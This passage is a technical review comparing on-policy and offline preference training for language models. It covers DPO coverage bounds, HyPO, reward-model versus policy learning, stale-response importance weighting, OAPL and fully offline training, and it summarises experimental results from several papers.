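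A single sample from the distant policy will probably reveal this. A KL penalty estimated from the policy's own samples will reflect the drift even if nobody knows whether C is any good. A reward model also scores C. Suppose it scores A 1.16 points above B, which matches the 76%. The distant policy then does better on the full objective only if the reward model scores C about 1.8 points above A. That could happen by mistake, because the reward model learned from the same comparisons, none of which involved C. DPO gives the two policies the same loss regardless of how good C is.

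The DPO loss permits the distant policy but does not push towards it. If training could adjust each response separately, gradient descent from the reference model would end at probabilities of about 0.73, 0.18 and 0.08, close to the nearby policy. But in a real network all responses share the same weights, so lowering B's probability may raise C's.

### How much coverage each method needs

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves that this weakness separates offline from online methods. It uses a more extreme version of the example, in which the reference model never answers C. Suppose DPO learns the scores of A and B almost perfectly, but sets both too low by 5% of $\beta$. The probabilities of A and B then add up to about 95%, and C gets the remaining 5%. The reference model gives C zero probability, so the KL divergence is infinite and the objective is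 minus infinity. A small average error on the dataset therefore doesn't limit how bad the policy can be.

To rule this out for DPO, they need global coverage, meaning a number $C_{\text{glo}}$ such that

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\text{glo}}$$

for every response and every possible policy $\pi$. Online reinforcement learning needs only local coverage, a similar limit $C_{\text{loc}}$ for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. Let $J$ be the objective with its KL penalty, $\pi^*$ the best policy, and $\varepsilon$ the mean squared error of the learned scores on the reference model's responses. Then, up to constant factors,

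$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{DPO}})\lesssim C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon},\qquad J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_{\text{online}})\lesssim C_{\text{loc}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

The online policy stays near the reference model because moving away can improve its score only by a limited amount. If the reward model's scores all lie between $-R$ and $R$, the average score can rise by at most $2R$. Training could also choose the reference model itself, which has no KL penalty, so the best policy's penalty is at most $2R$ and its KL divergence is at most $2R/\beta$. DPO has no such limit because its implicit score, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, can grow without bound.

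The proof assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, comparisons of the reference model's own responses, and an online stage that finds the true optimum. Its most important assumption is that the reward model's scores are limited. Song and colleagues acknowledge that without this limit, online training would fail on the same counterexample. They justify the limit by arguing that developers routinely clip or normalise rewards.

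These are worst-case guarantees, and they are very loose for a real language model. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{235}$ different responses of 50 tokens. At least one of these must have a probability of $10^{-235}$ or less, so $C_{\text{glo}}$ is at least $10^{235}$ and the DPO guarantee has no practical use. The online guarantee is better but still weak, because with scores between −1 and 1 and $\beta$ at 0.05, the limit on the KL divergence is 40 nats, and even a modest KL divergence allows a few responses to become vastly more likely. The theorem shows how DPO can fail where online training cannot, but it doesn't show how much of the measured gap comes from such failures.

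HyPO, a method from the same paper, keeps the DPO loss on the offline pairs and adds a KL penalty estimated from the policy's own samples. Nobody scores these samples, so they measure only how far the policy has drifted from the reference model. In a summarisation test with Pythia-2.8B, HyPO raised the win rate from DPO's 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49 nats. With Pythia-1.4B, the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%. Both win rates were below those PPO had reached in earlier work.

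Controlling drift therefore seems to explain part of the gap. Swamy and colleagues doubt that it explains the whole gap, partly because their online and offline runs used the same form of regularisation and still differed. They also point to SimPO, an offline method that does well on several benchmarks without a reference model.

Moving probability to an unseen response C can also be right, if C resembles A in whatever made A better than B. Song and colleagues prove that when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, DPO can make the best response more likely even though it isn't in the dataset, while making every response in the dataset less likely. Falling probabilities for the winning responses are therefore not enough to show that training has gone wrong.

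### Coverage that improves during training

Song and colleagues treat coverage as fixed, but *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) examines how it changes during training. As the policy improves, its responses become more like those of the target policy, so the next comparisons are more informative and improve the policy further.

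In their model, each response has a fixed list of $d$ features, and a policy multiplies the initial model's probabilities by a factor that depends on a weighted sum of them:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\theta^\top\phi(x,y)\big)$$

Learning then means finding the right $d$ weights. If politeness were one of the features and the current policy's responses were all about equally polite, comparing them would show little about how much judges value politeness. Coverage, $C$, measures this problem as the largest factor, over all combinations of features, by which the target policy's responses vary more than the sampled responses. A large $C$ means poor coverage.

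Suppose the initial weights are at most a distance $R$ from the right ones, and we want to get within $\varepsilon$ of them. In the worst case, any method that compares only the initial policy's responses needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons. On-policy DPO, which collects new comparisons every round, needs roughly the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C\ln(R/\varepsilon)$. If $C$ is 10,000, $R$ is 5 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the offline method needs about a million comparisons and on-policy DPO needs about 39,000. These figures leave out constants that could be large, so they show only how the two requirements scale.

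Both methods need about $C$ comparisons to get started, because every response initially comes from the same poor source. The offline learner has to reach its final precision using only responses from that source. The on-policy learner moves to a better source after each round, and each round cuts the error by a constant factor, so it needs few rounds.

The result assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, that the target policy can be written in the form above, and that its responses vary in every combination of features. It also assumes that coverage worsens in a regular way with distance from the target and that $\beta$ is about $1/R$. Most importantly, it assumes that the trusted judge gives true verdicts on the new responses every round. If a reward model replaces the judge, the policy converges on the reward model's preferences instead. The theorem therefore applies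 most directly when both the responses and the judgments are fresh, and it doesn't explain why fresh responses help when the only human judgments are old.

Even within this theory, sampling doesn't have to be purely on-policy. Kim and colleagues design a fixed distribution of prompts and responses whose features vary in all the useful directions, and draw half of each round's pairs from it. Two rounds are then enough, and the bound no longer depends on $C$. However, computing the distribution requires a separate calculation for every prompt, and they leave open whether this is avoidable.

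They also trained Pythia-1.4B to summarise posts for five rounds, with a larger reward model labelling fresh on-policy pairs each round. A comparison run made five passes over the pairs from round one. The on-policy run kept improving, while the comparison run levelled off and even got worse after its first pass. This fits the theory, but fresh pairs would also prevent overfitting from repeated training on the same pairs.

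### Learning to score before learning to write

The summarisation experiment by Swamy and colleagues used no new human judgments, so something else must explain the benefit there. They accept that sampling creates no information about what people prefer, but they argue that a reward model makes better use of the information in the old comparisons.

Judging whether a summary covers the main points is easier than writing one that does. A simple scoring rule may therefore be enough to explain the preference comparisons, and neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples. Reinforcement learning then searches for the best policy under that rule. DPO instead searches among all the policies the network can express, including many that fit the comparisons but aren't the best under any simple rule.

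They prove that the two routes would give the same result if DPO could be restricted to policies that are optimal for simple scoring rules, assuming the policy network can represent those policies. The only way they know to impose this restriction is to learn a reward model first and then optimise against it.

A reward model can be simpler to learn than a policy, even though DPO treats the policy as a reward model, because a reward model scores a finished response while a policy generates one token at a time. Halfway through a summary, the probability of the next word has to reflect how good all the possible endings would be. Reinforcement learning works these values out from the scoring rule, while DPO has to learn them from the comparisons.

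Two measurements support this account. First, an ordinary reward model predicted unseen preferences better than a network of the same size that scored responses through its token probabilities. With 1.4 billion parameters, the likelihoods were 0.593 and 0.567, compared with 0.526 for DPO's implicit reward model. Second, Swamy and colleagues used reward models of different sizes to pick the best of up to 25 summaries. A 1.4-billion-parameter reward model chose about as well as one with 6.9 billion, but a larger policy produced better summaries, which suggests that scoring responses takes a smaller network than writing them.

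Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO raised the win rate only from 56.1% to 56.6% with Pythia-1.4B, and from 60.8% to 61.2% with Pythia-2.8B. These small gains are evidence against the explanation that extra samples simply make training easier, since more of them should then help.

Another possibility is that reward models make better use of the varied responses in the human dataset, which came from many models. To test this, the group built a narrower dataset in which the SFT model wrote all the responses and GPT-4o labelled the pairs. The table gives win rates for Pythia-1.4B against human-written summaries, as judged by GPT-4o.

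| Training | Human comparisons of various models' summaries (%) | GPT-4o's comparisons of the SFT model's summaries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 56.8 |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2 | not reported |
| Online DPO, starting from the SFT model | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO model | 59.3 | 65.2 |

Online training still helped with the narrower dataset, which counts against this explanation. The table also shows that the gain depended on which model produced the responses. With human comparisons, online DPO from the SFT model beat offline DPO by 6.4 points. When the offline pairs also came from the SFT model, the lead was only 2 points. Training the offline DPO model further on its own new samples then added 8.4 points to its score. Some of this would have come from the extra training alone, but a second offline pass added only 2.5 points in the other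 experiment.

These runs were "online" only in a limited sense. To save compute, the group sampled once from the starting model before each round of training and didn't refresh the samples as the model changed. The gains therefore came from using the model's own recent responses and didn't require continuous sampling.

The strongest test of the theory used tasks where scoring an output is no easier than writing one. If the theory is right, online training should lose its advantage on these tasks, and it did in both cases tested.

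- **Two-word summaries.** With so few tokens, choosing the best response is almost the same problem as scoring the candidates. Offline DPO won 21.9% of comparisons, and a further online round raised this only to 23.2%.
- **Word overlap with a hidden summary.** The group scored each response by ROUGE-L, which measures how many of its words match a human-written summary in the same order. The reward model never sees that summary, so to score accurately it would have to know the text, and then writing it would be trivial. Offline DPO scored 0.354, and a further online round gave 0.352.

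Other theories could account for these results. Limiting responses to two words leaves far fewer possible responses, so a fixed dataset covers them better, and coverage theory would also imply a smaller gap. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model may have been too poor to provide useful guidance. The explanation remains plausible, but the evidence comes from small models and one kind of task.

### Ranking responses well but writing worse ones

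Tang and colleagues tested five possible explanations for why sampling from the current model helps, using four public datasets. One contains comparisons of summaries, two contain Anthropic's comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the fourth comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. They trained an 11-billion-parameter model as the trusted judge and used it to relabel each dataset. The policies and the preference model that guided online training each had 770 million parameters.

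One study compared online and offline policies that had moved equally far from the SFT model, as measured by KL divergence. The online policies generally had higher win rates at the same distance, and their best results beat those of the offline policies on all four datasets. The lead was clearest for summarisation and helpfulness. If anything, the comparison favoured offline training, because the researchers tried many settings for it and only one for online training.

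| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online data cover more responses | Train offline on a shuffled copy of an online run's data | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The offline responses are too poor | Use pairs written by the finished online policy | Win rates stay low |
| Offline policies rank responses badly | Compare ranking accuracy with win rate | Almost no correlation |
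| The loss depends on contrasting winners with losers | Train only on the winners | The gap remains, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The policies are too small | Use policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrows slowly |

In the shuffling test, a new model trained on the saved data in its original order reproduces the online run almost exactly, because it starts from the same weights and makes the same updates. Thorough shuffling removes most of the benefit, even though the responses and labels haven't changed. Light shuffling does no harm, which agrees with Lanchantin and colleagues' finding that slightly outdated responses work well.

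A theory that considers only which comparisons a dataset contains can't explain this. Song and colleagues say that their analysis leaves out how optimisation proceeds. Timing is a natural explanation, though one experiment can't settle the mechanism. Early in a shuffled run, the model trains on many responses that it wouldn't write yet, and late in the run it trains on many that it would no longer write.

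The test with better responses supports the same conclusion. The finished online policy, which had very high win rates, wrote both responses in each pair, and the trusted judge compared them. A policy trained offline on these pairs performed far worse than the online policy. Pairs with at least one response from the SFT model worked better, even when the other came from a less advanced policy. For a model starting from SFT, the responses' closeness to its own mattered more than their quality.

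Online policies wrote better responses than offline policies, even though they were worse at ranking the dataset's pairs of responses. A policy can be used to rank two responses by checking which one training has made relatively more likely. Offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the pairs correctly this way, while online policies did no better than chance.

An offline policy can get better at ranking texts that it would hardly ever write, because the winner's probability can fall during training as long as the loser's falls faster. In all the runs, the dataset's winning responses became less likely over time, and the fall was steepest offline. In online training, both responses are sampled from the current policy, so changing their probabilities directly changes what it writes next.

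Later work confirms parts of this. Swamy and colleagues also found that separate reward models rank responses better than policies of the same size. In their experiments, however, better ranking was associated with better results, because they used the ranker to choose among finished summaries. Ranking ability seems useful for selecting responses, but a policy that ranks responses well doesn't necessarily generate good ones. Kim and colleagues found that on-policy DPO still had an advantage with an 8-billion-parameter chat model, so the gap isn't confined to the small models that Tang and colleagues mostly used.

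However, when training used only the winners, the shuffled data did about as well as the online run, so coverage may explain the gap for that loss. On two of the three datasets tested, the shuffled data also came closer to the online results as the policies got larger, so order may matter less for larger models.

### Human perception, or a reference model that keeps up?

*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) offers a very different explanation, based on prospect theory, which describes in behavioural economics how people judge uncertain outcomes. People tend to overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes, so a 20% chance of winning the top prize may feel like 30%.

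The paper applies this to language models by treating the logarithm of $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as a response's outcome. It argues that training serves people best when the responses are drawn from the distribution people think the model produces. That perceived distribution is a distorted version of the real one, so the model's own samples are closer to it than another model's. The paper also proves that the clipping in PPO and GRPO is a limiting case of sampling with this distortion.

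If this is right, developers could get the same benefit from offline data by changing the training method. Liu and colleagues change it by regularly replacing the reference model with the policy from the previous step and by limiting each token's probability ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48 before computing the loss.

The first experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with the same prompts and reward model in every run. Ordinary online training gave win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of offline training, depending on the loss. With the two changes, offline training matched online training. The second experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with GRPO, collecting new samples only every 64 steps. This normally hurt performance, but with the two changes the model reached 59.3% on MATH500, the same as the fully online run.

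These results matter whether or not the psychology is right, and the experiments hardly test it. No people judged the responses, and the theory assumes that people perceive text the way they perceive money gambles. Most of the improvement came from updating the reference model. Without those updates, clipping did no better than ordinary offline training. A simpler explanation is that a moving reference model limits each step without tying the policy to its starting point. This would also explain why the method works in mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong however people perceive it.

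The finding also strengthens the doubt about Lanchantin and colleagues' maths comparison, where only the online and semi-online DPO runs updated the reference model.

Even with this method, training on offline data doesn't always match online training. Liu and colleagues trained Gemma2-27B-Instruct on two datasets with the same prompts but responses from different small models, and only one of the trained models matched online training. They also had to adjust the learning rate or the limit on gradient size, and in mathematics the run collapsed if they updated the reference model at every step.

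### Does on-policy training forget less?

Training a model for one purpose can damage its other abilities. On-policy training might do less damage, because it adjusts responses the model already gives and so may need to change the model less. Results for HyPO offer some support. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversation, DPO lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO lowered it only to 8.09. But the two methods barely differed on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where the model's score fell from 74.9% to 73.6% with DPO and to 73.8% with HyPO.

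Kim and colleagues tested the same starting model after three rounds of on-policy DPO and after three passes of off-policy DPO.

| Benchmark | Before DPO | Off-policy DPO | On-policy DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 66.8 | 67.1 | 67.1 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 75.9 | 76.5 | 77.3 |
| ARC (science questions) | 62.5 | 65.6 | 64.5 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 52.5 | 57.2 | 55.5 |
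| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 78.9 | 80.2 | 80.5 |

Neither method caused any forgetting on these tests, so the tests can't show which causes less. Maths scores fell during Lanchantin and colleagues' online chat training, so on-policy training doesn't always prevent forgetting.

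## When are older or borrowed responses good enough?

Responses from other models or people can train a model about as well as its own responses do, provided that the preferred ones are good. In creative writing they may work better. Responses from an earlier version of the policy get further out of date as training continues. Ordinary GRPO can collapse when they are a few dozen updates old, but methods designed for old responses have worked with ones several hundred updates old. Wholly offline training has also produced strong models, and the best examples used data generated by the model's own starting checkpoint, which makes the data nearly on-policy at first.

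### Responses from other models

In *SIMPLEMIX* (2025), Li and Khashabi compared borrowed responses with a model's own, using the DPO loss and the same number of pairs in each arm. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tulu-3-8B-SFT, a related open model that had only undergone supervised fine-tuning. The borrowed responses came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses to about 60,000 prompts from models ranging from GPT-4 to small open ones. In the other arm, each starting model answered the same prompts. A 27-billion-parameter reward model chose the winners and losers.

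Whether Llama's own responses or borrowed ones worked better depended on the task. When Li and Khashabi divided the AlpacaEval prompts by type, Llama's own responses gave length-controlled win rates that were 5.72 points higher in mathematics and 7.02 points higher in coding. Borrowed responses did better by 2.85 points in creative writing and 3.29 points in personal recommendations. Response length did not explain the pattern. Li and Khashabi conclude that on-policy data suits tasks with objectively right answers, while off-policy data suits tasks where people's preferences differ.

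The evidence for this is fairly thin. AlpacaEval's judge compares responses without checking whether the answers are correct, so even the maths result shows only which solutions the judge preferred. Each category also contains only some of the benchmark's prompts, so a gap of three points could be noise. The result is compatible with Lanchantin and colleagues' chat runs, where fresh responses helped a great deal, because the two experiments made different comparisons. Both of Lanchantin and colleagues' arms used the model's own responses and differed in when the model wrote them. Li and Khashabi's "on-policy" responses all came from the starting model before training, so their experiment tests whether it matters which model wrote the responses, but not when.

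Over the whole of AlpacaEval, the two sources were almost equal, and an even mixture beat both.

| Training pairs | Tulu, UltraFeedback | Tulu, HelpSteer2 | Llama, UltraFeedback | Llama, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 8.5 | 8.5 | 24.4 | 24.4 |
| Borrowed responses | 14.2 | 14.7 | 27.9 | 24.8 |
| The model's own responses | 15.2 | 15.3 | 27.3 | 25.1 |
| Half of each | 20.6 | 21.1 | 29.4 | 29.1 |

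HelpSteer2 is a second public preference dataset. The mixture's average gain over a single source was 6.03 points for Tulu and 3.0 points for Llama. The paper's abstract gives the Tulu figure as the average gain. The mixture also beat HyPO, which uses the model's own samples only to measure drift, by 1.5 to 2.9 points.

Borrowed responses are more varied because they come from many models, but results from Li and Khashabi suggest that they helped mainly by being better. To test the effect of variety, Li and Khashabi made Llama's own responses more varied, either by sampling less probable tokens more often or by asking for a different answer each time. Win rates after DPO on these responses were between 21.4% and 26.9%, compared with 29.4% for the mixture. The reward model also scored the varied responses much lower than the mixed ones.

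They also trained on subsets of UltraFeedback. The pairs with the highest reward usually worked better than the pairs the starting model was most likely to write. Mixing the best 40% of the borrowed pairs with an equal number of the model's own pairs did better than the ordinary mixture. For choosing among borrowed responses, quality seems a better guide than closeness to the model.

### Which half of the pair matters?

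The quality of the winning response mattered more than that of the losing one in an experiment by Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), reported in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* They ranked five responses to each prompt by reward score and trained Tulu-3-8B-SFT on different combinations. On UltraFeedback prompts, with the worst response as the loser, changing the winner from the second-worst response to the best raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When they kept the best response as the winner and varied the loser, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%.

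The quality of the preferred response mattered more than how much better it was than the rejected one. Improving the preferred responses while keeping the gap roughly constant added 7.1 to 8.7 points, whereas widening the gap with identical preferred responses added only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

A formula from the same paper helps to explain this. If winners and losers are independent draws from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

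$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

This holds whether or not people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. If $\beta$ is 1 and the losers come from the reference model, $\pi_l$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel, and the policy reproduces the distribution of the winners. Pan and colleagues infer that a model is unlikely to become much better than the winners it learns from. But their formula doesn't impose a strict limit, because a smaller $\beta$ exaggerates the differences between winners and losers. If a response makes up 12% of the winners and 10% of the losers, the ratio is 1.2. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the formula raises this ratio to the tenth power, which multiplies the response's probability by about 6 before normalisation. A smaller $\beta$ would also exaggerate a difference that arose by chance.

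They also tested a half-online version of DPO, in which the winners were fixed, high-quality responses and the losers were sampled from the current policy. For small $\beta$, this is mathematically close to supervised fine-tuning on the winners with a KL penalty. In practice the two methods scored similarly, at 37.6% and 35.8% on UltraFeedback and at 19.0% and 18.7% on a smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2. So sampling losers from the current policy added little when all the winners were excellent.

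Replacing a small share of the losing responses with the model's own had a larger effect in another test. When the winning responses were good, using 10% on-policy data raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% and the score on school maths problems from 80.8% to 82.2%, although TruthfulQA fell by about two points. When the winning responses were poor, the AlpacaEval win rate rose only from 25.8% to 27.7%. Raising the on-policy share to 20% brought no further benefit. The researchers didn't test larger shares, citing reports that too much on-policy data makes training unstable. Li and Khashabi found that 50% on-policy data worked best, but the model had also written the winning responses in their on-policy pairs, so the two percentages aren't comparable.

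These results seem to contradict Tang and colleagues' finding that excellent responses from a finished online policy made poor offline training data. But both responses in each of those pairs came from the advanced policy, so the pairs contained little information about how good responses differ from those the SFT model was writing. Pairs that included an SFT response worked better. A borrowed response may therefore be most useful as the preferred one in a pair whose rejected response resembles the model's current output. This explanation fits both sets of results, though neither experiment tested it directly.

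### Why developers train on older responses

The usual reason to train on responses from an earlier version of the policy is speed. Responses to hard problems vary enormously in length, and a strictly on-policy run has to wait for the longest one in each batch before it can update the model. Asynchronous training removes the wait by letting some machines generate responses continuously while others update the weights, so the policy has changed by the time a response reaches the trainer.

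In 2024 Noukhovitch and colleagues applied this approach to learning from human feedback and called it asynchronous RLHF. This and later systems ran up to three times as fast as synchronous training, according to *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Some mismatch exists even without a delay, because developers typically generate text with one program and train with another, and the two can compute slightly different probabilities from identical weights.

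The standard correction is importance weighting. Let $\mu$ be the older policy that wrote a response. The trainer multiplies the response's contribution by

$$w(x,y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}$$

Suppose the older policy gave answers A and B equally often, while the current one would give A 80% of the time and B 20%. Weighting each A by 1.6 and each B by 0.4 makes the old batch match, on average, one generated by the current policy.

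The correction is right on average, but it can be far off in a finite batch because a response's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the current policy makes every token in a 1,000-token response 1% more likely, the weight is about 21,000, compared with about 1/23,000 if every token is 1% less likely. In practice, some tokens become more likely and others less, so their ratios partly cancel, but after enough updates a few responses can still outweigh the rest of the batch.

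Huang and colleagues measure this with the effective sample size:

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If 63 responses have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the batch of 64 has an effective sample size of only 2.6 equally weighted responses, and the update depends mostly on the one with the large weight. Developers therefore often cap the weights. A cap of 8 would reduce random error by raising the effective sample size to about 40, but it would add systematic error because the batch would no longer represent the current policy correctly.

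Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* that clipping in PPO and GRPO doesn't always keep the policy being trained close to the one that generated the responses. The two are identical at the first update after a refresh, so clipping has no effect on that update. One large step can then move the trained policy far away, and clipping does not bring it back.

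Capped weights did not prevent collapse in experiments by Huang and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems with responses up to 10 updates old, using the cap that had postponed collapse longest in earlier trials. The effective sample size fell first, then the KL divergence between the old and current policies rose sharply and accuracy dropped abruptly. In a harder task, where the model used tools over many turns, training with capped weights collapsed with a lag of only two updates. They left out a KL penalty, which might have slowed the drift, because they found that it limited learning.

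Their own method reduces the learning rate when the effective sample size falls, halving it if the sample size drops to a quarter of its on-policy value. They also change the baseline that the trainer subtracts from each reward so that it adds as little random error as possible. They report stable training with lags of up to 128 updates. On the tool-use task, with a lag of two, the method matched the best accuracy of synchronous training in about 42 hours instead of 105.

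### How much lag causes collapse?

In measurements from 2026, how old responses could be before training suffered depended on the set-up. *GAC* (2026) trained models with GRPO on responses of varying age. At a lag of 16, accuracy on seven reasoning benchmarks fell well below that of synchronous training, and at a lag of 32 the run collapsed. With the paper's correction, Qwen3-8B scored 53.7% at a lag of 16, compared with 53.8% for synchronous GRPO. Other off-policy methods scored four to five points lower.

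Old responses can slow learning long before training collapses. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) varied the maximum lag the trainer would accept and found that higher limits slowed early progress. The paper separates the lag that builds up while the model generates a response from the lag that builds up while the finished response waits for the trainer. Shortening the queue reduces only the second, so a very long response may already be stale when the model finishes writing it.

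Staleness depends on how far each update moves the model, as well as on the number of updates. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied both the learning rate, $\eta$, and the number of updates, $S$, between refreshes of the copy that generates responses. Just before a refresh, the policy is $S-1$ updates ahead of that copy, and each update moves the weights by an amount roughly proportional to $\eta$. The error from stale responses can therefore grow roughly in proportion to $S\eta$, and it returns to zero at each refresh.

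In their experiments, the boundary between stable and unstable runs lay near a constant value of $S\eta$. If the highest safe learning rate is $10^{-6}$ with a refresh every 8 updates, it would be about $2.5\times10^{-7}$ with a refresh every 32. This is one reason no single lag is safe for every project. It may also help explain how Lanchantin and colleagues could refresh only every 100 updates in mathematics without measurably worse results, though they used DPO and the new results are for GRPO.

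The second result is that unstable runs collapsed when the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates reached roughly the same value. Halving the learning rate could therefore double the number of updates before a collapse without preventing it. Developers who stop watching after a long period of improvement may mistake a run that will collapse later for a stable one.

These laws come from GRPO runs without correction for stale data, on Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and on Qwen3-8B. For the timing result, the group tested Qwen3-8B at only one refresh interval. "Stable" means that training did not collapse before the run ended. The theoretical limit on the error from old responses relies on the assumption that the error keeps pushing the policy in the same direction from one refresh to the next.

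### A loss that expects old responses

Ritter and colleagues don't try to make old responses look on-policy. Their method, called OAPL, starts from the relation behind DPO, in which the reward equals $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. They replace the fixed reference model with $\mu$, the older policy that wrote the responses. OAPL estimates the prompt term, which cancels out in DPO, from a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt:

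$$\hat V(x)=\beta\log\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y_i)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Training then minimises the squared difference between the two sides of the equation:

$$\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}-\big(r(x,y)-\hat V(x)\big)\Big)^2$$

With four answers, one right (reward 1) and three wrong (reward 0), and $\beta$ set to 1, the estimate $\hat V$ is 0.36, so the targets are +0.64 for the right answer and −0.36 for each wrong one. These targets train the model to make the right answer 1.9 times as likely as it was under the older policy, and each wrong answer 0.7 times as likely. Once the model reaches those values, training stops pushing the probabilities further. If $\hat V$ is exact, the best policy is the same whichever policy supplied the responses, so the method needs no importance weights. Ritter and colleagues use different values of $\beta$ in the two formulas,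 so this guarantee is only approximate.

Researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking on mathematics with OAPL, refreshing the model that generated the responses every 50 updates. For comparison, they used GRPO with importance weights and responses at most one update old. Despite its older data, OAPL scored higher on all three competition benchmarks with 1, 5 or 10 attempts at each problem. OAPL training also remained stable with a refresh every 100 updates. The variety of the model's responses collapsed under GRPO but not under OAPL, which probably contributed to OAPL's lead when the model had several attempts.

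For programming, Ritter and colleagues sampled 8 responses to each prompt from a 14-billion-parameter model, trained it on them for about 400 updates, then sampled again on 4,000 prompts and trained once more. The resulting model matched or slightly outperformed DeepCoder, a public model trained from the same starting model with a version of GRPO. OAPL used about 200,000 responses and DeepCoder about 650,000, or 580,000 if DeepCoder's shorter responses count as half. The comparison slightly favours OAPL, because Ritter and colleagues reported the best of four checkpoints and used their own, lower measurement of DeepCoder's score after failing to reproduce the published 60.6%.

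These results show that reinforcement learning for reasoning doesn't require strictly on-policy data. Because the loss changed along with the lag, we can't conclude that old responses are better than new ones. OAPL also keeps the policy close to a recent version of itself, much as Liu and colleagues did when they updated the reference model during training. Staying close may matter more than how often the responses change.

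### Training entirely offline from the model's own responses

In *PCL-Reasoner-V1.5*, Lu, Fan and colleagues (2026) went further and sampled only once. They first used supervised training to teach their 32-billion-parameter maths model from 666,000 solutions borrowed from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. After this stage, the model already scored 85.7% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and 84.2% on the 2025 AIME.

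They then had that checkpoint write eight answers to each of 6,068 hard questions, and another model marked the answers as right or wrong. They removed questions whose answers were all right or all wrong, along with very long correct answers. This left 30,215 responses, split almost evenly between right and wrong. They trained on this fixed set for 800 updates, or a little over three passes. The scores rose to 90.9% and 85.6%.

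The starting checkpoint had written every response, so the data were on-policy at the first update and became less so as the model changed. Lu and colleagues expected little drift because the model was already strong, but they conceded that a fixed dataset limits how far it can go, since the model can't discover solutions that build on its own improvement.

The gains are real but modest. Each AIME edition has 30 problems, so the 5.2-point gain on AIME 2024 amounts to about one and a half problems, and the 1.4-point gain on AIME 2025 to less than half of one. Lu and colleagues averaged scores over 32 attempts per problem, which reduces sampling noise but doesn't make up for the small number of problems. The trained model also wrote much longer answers, averaging nearly 40,000 tokens on the 2025 problems, up from 26,000. Lu and colleagues argue that offline training is more stable and efficient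 than GRPO, but they didn't run GRPO on the same model.

*OffSeeker*, the offline research agent, combines the two kinds of data in the same order. Its supervised stage trained on 33,000 successful search records from other models. Its DPO stage then trained on attempts by the resulting checkpoint, so the data was nearly on-policy when that stage began. The DPO stage raised the 8-billion-parameter model's scores on all six benchmarks by 1.0 to 3.9 points.

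WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size trained with online reinforcement learning, scores higher on three of the six benchmarks and lower on the other three. The agents also had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of online training. *OffSeeker* lists scores for two other agents before and after reinforcement learning. WebSailor-V2, a 30-billion-parameter agent, gained between 7 and 16 points on four benchmarks. DeepDive-9B gained at most 3 points on three benchmarks and lost slightly on one. Offline DPO's small gains therefore compare well with DeepDive-9B's gains from online training but poorly with WebSailor-V2's.

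### Training entirely offline from people's responses

A model can also learn from responses that no version of it has written. In September 2026, Anand, Pachika and colleagues published *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse*, a study of six code models trained on human-written programs. They took 8,321 submissions to 609 problems from CodeNet, a public archive that records whether each program passed its tests. A correct program received a reward of 1, one that didn't compile received −1, and other failures received rewards in between. Training compared four submissions to the same problem and made the better ones more likely, as GRPO does, but sampled nothing from the model.

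The table gives the percentage of problems solved on MBPP, a test of simple Python programming, with the best learning rate for each model.

| Model | Before training | Best result | Epoch of best result | After 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 0 | 48 | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 13 | 54 | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen 7B | 64 | 79 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek 1.3B | 56 | 57 | 5 | 57 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | 3 | 34 | 4 | 11 |
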